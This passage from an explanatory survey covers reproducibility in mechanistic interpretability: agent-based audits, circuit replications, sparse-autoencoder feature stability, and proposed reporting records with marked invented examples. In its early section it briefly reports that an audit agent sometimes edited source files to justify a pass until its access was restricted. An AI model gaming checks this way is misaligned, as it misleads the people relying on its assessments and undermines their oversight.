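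The judges found 87 problems. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the judges had missed. For example, the report on one AI-generated study described the proposed circuit as important, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. The judge had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

Some of the 51 problems are differences of interpretation, such as whether copied code counts as redundant. The total is also uncertain, because an appendix gives averages that add up to 4.57 extra problems per project, or about 137 in total. The two totals presumably reflect different ways of counting problems.

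Three of the paper's own authors rated the agent's assessments, with only one author judging each project. The average rating was above 4.7 out of 5, but independent judges might have been less generous. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access to those files.

Six of the ten human-written repositories passed the check for reporting uncertainty or statistical significance, but none of the twenty AI-generated projects did. This result is directly relevant to the percentages discussed in earlier sections.

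### Redoing six circuit analyses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce published explanations of circuits. They gave the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six known circuits, so it did not have to find the circuits itself. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and described what the component does. A language model then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

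The agent seemed competitive with the human experts but rarely matched them perfectly. A simpler system that was given one fixed set of experimental results did about as well. Comparing only the final answers doesn't measure whether the agent designed better experiments.

Both systems could also have learned some of the answers in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small without giving it any experiments, it correctly listed the heads in several of the published groups. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory. For a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not recall the paper, but its guess at the mechanism was broadly similar to the published one.

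The team mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled ones to test whether the systems used the evidence. Performance fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memorization alone can't explain the agreement. Below that level, performance hardly changed, possibly because the systems had memorized the circuit or because they could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

The published explanations were not always reliable either. Tigges and colleagues described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label might still be right for the original prompts.

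The evidence is stronger for the box task, because the new test used prompts from the same task. Prakash and colleagues, including four who also wrote the new study, had labelled 40 heads in a Llama model as fetching the correct object. When tested on 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to that object on more than half of them. An agent that described the other 28 accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

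### A test without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

½ × (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

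Each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in different groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
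| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups did better than random ones on every task, but their scores were low. Two heads in different layers may do the same job with differently encoded inputs, so swapping their weights could still cause damage.

The test covers only attention heads, and the paper gives no result for the sixth task, greater-than, whose circuit also includes MLPs. The test also scores only the groups, not their descriptions, so a correct group with the wrong label would score just as well. An agent that had memorised the published groups would get the same score as the experts.

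### Replication outside journals

Much of the checking in this field happens in preprints, blog posts and code repositories. Examples from earlier sections include inneratom-ai's reply to Cammarata on neurons, Brzozowski and Chung's reply on archetypal SAEs, and Ruscio and Thompson's correction of a double normalisation in their own preprint. Original findings also appear in informal places. The known results that Bai and colleagues gave their research agent included a circuit from an Alignment Forum post, one from a hackathon and one from the ARENA course, whose teaching materials include the solution.

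Audits and replications are useful, but it is hard to estimate from them how often published findings replicate. People often choose to check a finding because something looks wrong, and a replication that confirms the original result may never be made public.

None of the audits described here counted how many papers give an ambiguous layer number or feature index, and nobody seems to have published such a count. MechEvalAgent's checklist includes whether someone could reconstruct the experiment, which might reveal a missing hook point, but it has no separate item for one. Individual cases are easy to find. Haklay and colleagues' main text places the coloured-objects circuit in GPT-2 Medium, while an appendix places it in GPT-2 XL. Both models have a head 7 in layer 21, so a reader could not spot the mistake from the head numbers alone.

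Existing samples are also too small to estimate how common such problems are. Four of the ten human-written repositories failed the check on uncertainty. Even if Bai and colleagues had chosen the ten at random, the 95% Wilson interval for the true failure rate would run from 17% to 69%. An audit of about 100 randomly chosen papers could estimate the share with ambiguous addresses to within roughly ten percentage points.

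## What to report so that others can repeat a result

An audit of addresses would need a standard to compare papers with, and nobody seems to have published one for feature indices or layer numbers. Proposals exist for label scores, circuits and causal claims. They cover much of the information behind a percentage, but little that would help a reader find the right vector. The tables below list what to record for features, layers and percentages, and label each item as taken from those proposals or inferred from the failures in earlier sections.

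### Pass marks for label scores

Van der Ben and colleagues offer two tools to researchers who score feature labels with a language model. Their Stability Check repeats the scoring several times with one choice changed, such as the random draw of texts, and calculates two measures:

| Measure | Pass mark | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of the scores | At least 0.5 | Scores of individual features are unreliable |
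| Lift of the Jaccard index for top-K lists | At least 2 | The choice of top features is close to chance |

They recommend redrawing the texts by default, because this change needs the fewest resources and often reveals the most instability. Their own scores would fail this test, since no score reached an ICC of 0.5 for either model when they redrew only the texts.

In short lists, a single shared feature can be enough to reach the lift threshold, so researchers should also report the number of shared features.

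The ICC is also only an estimate. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the labelling model for Pythia, the simulation score passed with an ICC of 0.57 and the purity score failed with 0.48. The 95% intervals were 0.36 to 0.73 and 0.32 to 0.63, so the data don't justify calling one score reliable and the other unreliable.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text corpus
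- the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of random draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the labelling model
- at least one stability measure

The checklist leaves out the address of the SAE and the scoring model, although earlier work that the paper cites found that smaller scoring models give lower detection and fuzzing scores. Even the listed items are easy to miss. For example, the paper's main text calls its labelling model "Gemini Flash" and gives the version only through a citation.

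### Stability reports for circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard urge researchers to routinely report how much a circuit's edges and error vary over bootstrap samples of the prompts. They ask for a caveat if the circuit's average Jaccard index is below a tentative threshold of 0.8. The index averaged 0.56 across the models and tasks they tested, so their own circuits would generally need this caveat.

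They also want researchers to justify their search settings and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Lastly, they recommend varying the corrupted input. In one experiment with GPT-2 Small, they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. Researchers who report a circuit found at one noise strength should therefore state that strength.

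### Assumptions behind causal claims

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) addresses another omission, the assumptions behind causal claims. If replacing a head's activation changes a model's output, then the head can affect the output. To conclude that the head is part of the mechanism the model normally uses, a researcher must also assume that the replacement did not switch on a usually dormant pathway. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions, and they normally state them when they make causal claims.

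Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same in five steps:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, report a test or a sensitivity analysis, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

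These rules apply to an overlap percentage when a paper uses it to argue that a model solves two tasks with one mechanism, but not when the paper reports the percentage alone, which is not a causal claim. The rules also clarify the purpose of retraining experiments. Attributing a behaviour to one latent usually means assuming that the SAE has found a real unit of the model, and one way to test this assumption is to retrain the SAE with a new seed and check whether the latent returns.

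The evidence suggests that papers neglect such assumptions, but it is limited. One coder audited ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a section dedicated to assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers had such a section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen one in the main text. These coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26).

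### Reviewing that continues after publication

A paper can't include problems that people discover later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes continuous reviewing alongside peer review. Researchers could attach replications, negative results, corrections and comments to a finding at any time on a shared platform, and the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines.

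The platform would also record which results each claim depends on and alert the claim's followers if one of those results failed. For example, it would have alerted anyone who had built on Ruscio and Thompson's division of models into "answer-limited" and "alternative-limited" when Ruscio and Thompson withdrew it.

Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. In biology, MIAME (2001) sets out the minimum information that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. In medicine, GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. In software engineering, High Integrity C++ is a set of rules for writing reliable code for cars and aircraft.

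Lan and colleagues describe these standards but don't measure how much they helped. Reporting standards can help readers see that a sample is too small, but the gene lists in an earlier section suggest that they don't make results from small samples repeatable. Eight years after MIAME appeared, Kim still found that top-100 lists from samples of 100 patients overlapped by only about 1%.

The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues have yet to recruit the users it depends on. Checking other people's work brings little recognition, so they suggest public portfolios where researchers could collect their reviews and replications.

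### A record for a feature

This record uses a real Gemma Scope SAE, whose path appears in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*. An asterisk marks an invented value.

| Field | Worked example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | google/gemma-2-2b, revision 4f1c9a2* | Lan and colleagues |
| SAE repository and revision | google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res, revision 9d07e31* | Inferred |
| Path | layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71 | Inferred |
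| Hook point | blocks.20.hook_resid_post, original weights | Inferred |
| Width | 16,384 latents | Inferred |
| Average L0 | 71 | Inferred |
| Index | 4127*, counting from 0 | Inferred |
| Checksum of the weights file | SHA-256, 7be2…c90d* | Inferred |
| Start of the decoder vector | 0.0213, −0.0087, 0.0341, 0.0052* | Inferred |
| Test activation | 38.6 on the last token of "Water boils at 100 degrees"* | Inferred |

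Lan and colleagues say that before repeating an experiment, an auditor should fix which model checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code version and test set to use.

The last three fields catch different mistakes. SHA-256 turns a file into a 64-character string that changes if any part of the file changes, so it detects an altered upload. The decoder values detect a wrong index or a reordered dictionary. The test activation detects a wrong hook point, which would leave the other two fields unchanged.

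The decoder vector can't replace the test activation, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small synthetic model whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, the best match for 2 of the 22 features had an absolute cosine above 0.999 but never fired when the feature was present. Both latents pointed in the opposite direction to their features, but taking the absolute value removed the minus sign that would have shown this.

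Publishing the whole decoder vector is even better. For this model it has 2,304 numbers and takes up about 9 kilobytes. A reader could then find the latent in a reordered file, or steer with it after the dictionary was no longer online. With the encoder vector, the biases and the latent's threshold, a reader could also calculate its activation, except in a TopK SAE, where whether a latent stays active depends on all the others.

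Checksums are reliable for stored files but not for results that a reader has to recompute. Bal found that the same code with the same seeds produced files with different checksums, because the program saved its running time with the results and because parallel threads added numbers in different orders, which changed the last digits. Even after Bal fixed both problems, the Windows and Linux builds of the same PyTorch version rounded differently.

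Bal promises identical files only in one fixed software environment. In other environments, numbers should agree to within 0.01%, and counts that depend on a threshold should agree to within one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) avoids part of this problem by providing saved weights from before and after training for 200 runs, along with checksums for its data.

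### A record for a layer

Tsatsos has already published most of the information for this record. The example uses the layer that Tsatsos fixed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An asterisk again marks an invented value.

| Field | Worked example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting origin | Layer 18 of 28, counting from 0 (entry 19 of hidden_states) | Inferred; Tsatsos reports it |
| Site | Residual stream after the block | Inferred; Tsatsos reports it |
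| Normalisation | None | Inferred; Tsatsos reports it |
| Input | Raw text, no chat template or start token | Inferred; Tsatsos reports it |
| Library version | Transformers 5.19.0, fixed in the installation script* | Inferred; Tsatsos reports a version but did not fix it |
| Check value | Last token of "The cat sat on the mat": length 61.37; first four coordinates 0.412, −1.086, 0.233, 0.574* | Inferred |

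A check value lets a reader confirm everything above it with one short run. It should include some individual coordinates as well as the vector's length, because a few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest. Tsatsos found that cosines between unscaled vectors were unstable for this reason, ranging from 0.63 to 0.99 in one model family.

Researchers should calculate the check value in 32-bit precision if the model fits in memory, because neighbouring values in the 16-bit format bfloat16 differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, which is too coarse for Bal's tolerance of 0.01%. They should also calculate it for the entries on either side. If entries 18 and 20 give nearly the same value as entry 19, the check can't detect an off-by-one error.

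### A record for a percentage

Bal's paper on reproducibility gives two different denominators for the same percentage. In the abstract, Bal reports that, in a deliberately poor SAE, up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90 had a match that never fired. In the body, the 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and Bal mentions only one of the 17 as being above the threshold. When Bal retrained the SAE with more controlled software, 18 features passed and 3 of those (17%) had a match that never fired. The 77% and 17% are not comparable, because both the SAE and the denominator changed between the two runs.

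A vague claim about feature lists might read:

> 62% of the top features are identical.

This doesn't say how long the lists are, what they rank or where they came from. Here is a complete version, with invented numbers:

> For each of ten separate sets of 40 chemistry prompts, we listed the 100 latents with the highest average activation. Two of these lists shared 62 latents on average (62% of either list; 95% interval 58% to 66%). A chemistry list and a cooking list shared 41, and two random lists of 100 drawn from the 6,000 latents active on the chemistry prompts would share 1.7 on average. All indices come from the Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, with width 16k and average L0 71.

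The full record behind it is also invented:

| Field | Worked example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | Top-100 lists from two of ten sets of chemistry prompts, averaged over all 45 pairs | Inferred |
| Ranking score | Average activation over all tokens except the start token | Inferred |
| K | 100 | Inferred |
| Denominator | One list (100 latents) | Inferred |
| Pool size | 6,000 latents active on at least one of the 400 prompts | van der Ben and colleagues use it to calculate lift |
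| Sample size | 40 prompts per list, ten lists | Van der Ben and colleagues' checklist, adapted |
| Matching rule and threshold | Same index in the same dictionary; no threshold | Inferred |
| Chance level | 1.7 shared latents, or a lift of 37 for the overlap share | Van der Ben and colleagues, adapted |
| Unrelated topic | 41 latents shared with a list from 40 cooking prompts | Inferred |
| Interval | 58% to 66%, from the ten separate lists | *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, adapted |
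| Curve | Overlap at three values of K and three sample sizes | Inferred |

In this example, about two-thirds of the overlap also appears with the unrelated topic.

A report comparing two dictionaries should state the matching rule in full: how the researchers paired the latents, whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, what threshold they used, and whether they ignored the sign of the cosine. It should also state what the seeds fixed and whether the dictionaries shared a starting point. Karl Li gives a good example of how to report the first two items.

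For the curve, a small table is enough (again invented):

| K | 20 prompts per list | 40 prompts per list | 80 prompts per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 79% | 85% |
| 100 | 51% | 62% | 72% |
| 500 | 58% | 67% | 76% |

The overlap rises with the number of prompts at every K, so sampling noise explains part of the disagreement. The table also shows that the researchers did not pick the K with the highest overlap.

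None of this requires extra runs of the model if the researchers save every latent's average activation on every prompt, along with the number of tokens. For 400 prompts and 16,384 latents, the file is about 26 megabytes. If they publish it, readers can calculate the overlap for any K, denominator or sample size up to 200 prompts per list.

### What the extra work costs

Repeating label scores takes fairly few calls to a language model. With 250 features, five draws and only the detection score, a researcher needs 2,500 calls if each label and each score takes one call. Changing several choices together takes many more, because the number of calls grows with the number of combinations.

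For circuits, exact edge scores require two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small. Approximate scores take much less computation. Researchers who save them for each prompt can draw 100 bootstrap samples by averaging the saved scores again, and need further runs only to measure each new circuit's error. GPT-2 Small's edge scores for 1,000 prompts take up about 130 megabytes.

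Retraining SAEs takes the most compute of any item, and the number of seeds a paper needs depends on its claim. One extra SAE gives a useful estimate of the average overlap, because it provides thousands of latents to compare. A claim about a single feature needs many more SAEs. If the feature has probability p of appearing in each new SAE, the chance that it appears in all n of them is pⁿ. Five matches out of five therefore rule out a p below about 0.55 at 95% confidence, while ruling out a p below 0.95 would take 59 matches out of 59.

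Few teams can train 59 SAEs. A more realistic approach is to retrain the SAE once or a few times at the layer the main claim depends on, and to report that the feature "returned in three of three new SAEs" instead of calling it stable.

### Models that nobody outside can load

A company that studies its own closed model can't give readers the weights, and conference rules allow for this. The checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reprints, doesn't require authors to release code. It accepts detailed instructions, a model checkpoint or access to a hosted model as ways to make a result reproducible.

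Hosted access is useful only while it lasts, as the closure of Goodfire's interface showed. A company can still complete the percentage record, since none of its fields reveals the weights. For an address, it could publish a checksum of the file that holds the decoder vector. Outsiders could not use the feature, but an auditor with access could later confirm that the company had not substituted another feature. Outsiders could also run the same code on an open model to test the method, though not the finding about the closed model.

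Studies of open models can also be hard to repeat, because many use closed models to write and score labels. Publishing the prompts and raw responses lets readers recalculate the scores after a company withdraws the labelling model.

### How a complete record can mislead

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, as one of their examples shows. They imagine a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors keep the same model, code and test set, repeat part of the study with new seeds, and get similar results.

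Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several components that had seemed important have almost no effect, or the opposite effect. The conclusion was wrong even though the numbers were reproducible, and no field in the records above would have revealed the error.

Lin and Liu similarly warn that authors could respond to their proposal by pasting in standard paragraphs about assumptions. They want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate, but this again relies on the reviewer's judgment. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise describe passing their check as a minimum condition for valid scores, not a guarantee of them.

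Another objection is that standards could discourage new methods in a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. The objection is stronger against minimum scores than against reporting requirements, so for now it makes more sense to require only reporting. Having to report a revision number or a denominator doesn't restrict how anyone does research, whereas a required Jaccard index of 0.8 could lead researchers to choose whichever method produces it.

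### A minimum for a small team

A small team can do the most useful parts in about a day, without training anything:

1. Copy the SAE's full path, repository revision and index into the paper.
2. State which entry of hidden_states the layer corresponds to, and give one check value.
3. Write "62 of 100" instead of "62%", and give the number of features that could have made the list.
4. Split the prompts into two halves at random, make a list from each, and report how many features they share.
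5. Make one more list from prompts on an unrelated topic.
6. Publish the scores for each prompt.

The first two items take minutes and prevent the errors that are hardest for a reader to notice. Splitting the prompts in half is the easiest test of sampling noise, but the smaller samples will usually make the lists look less stable than they are. If the team trained its own SAE and can run one more experiment, it should retrain that SAE with a new seed and check whether the features named in the paper reappear.
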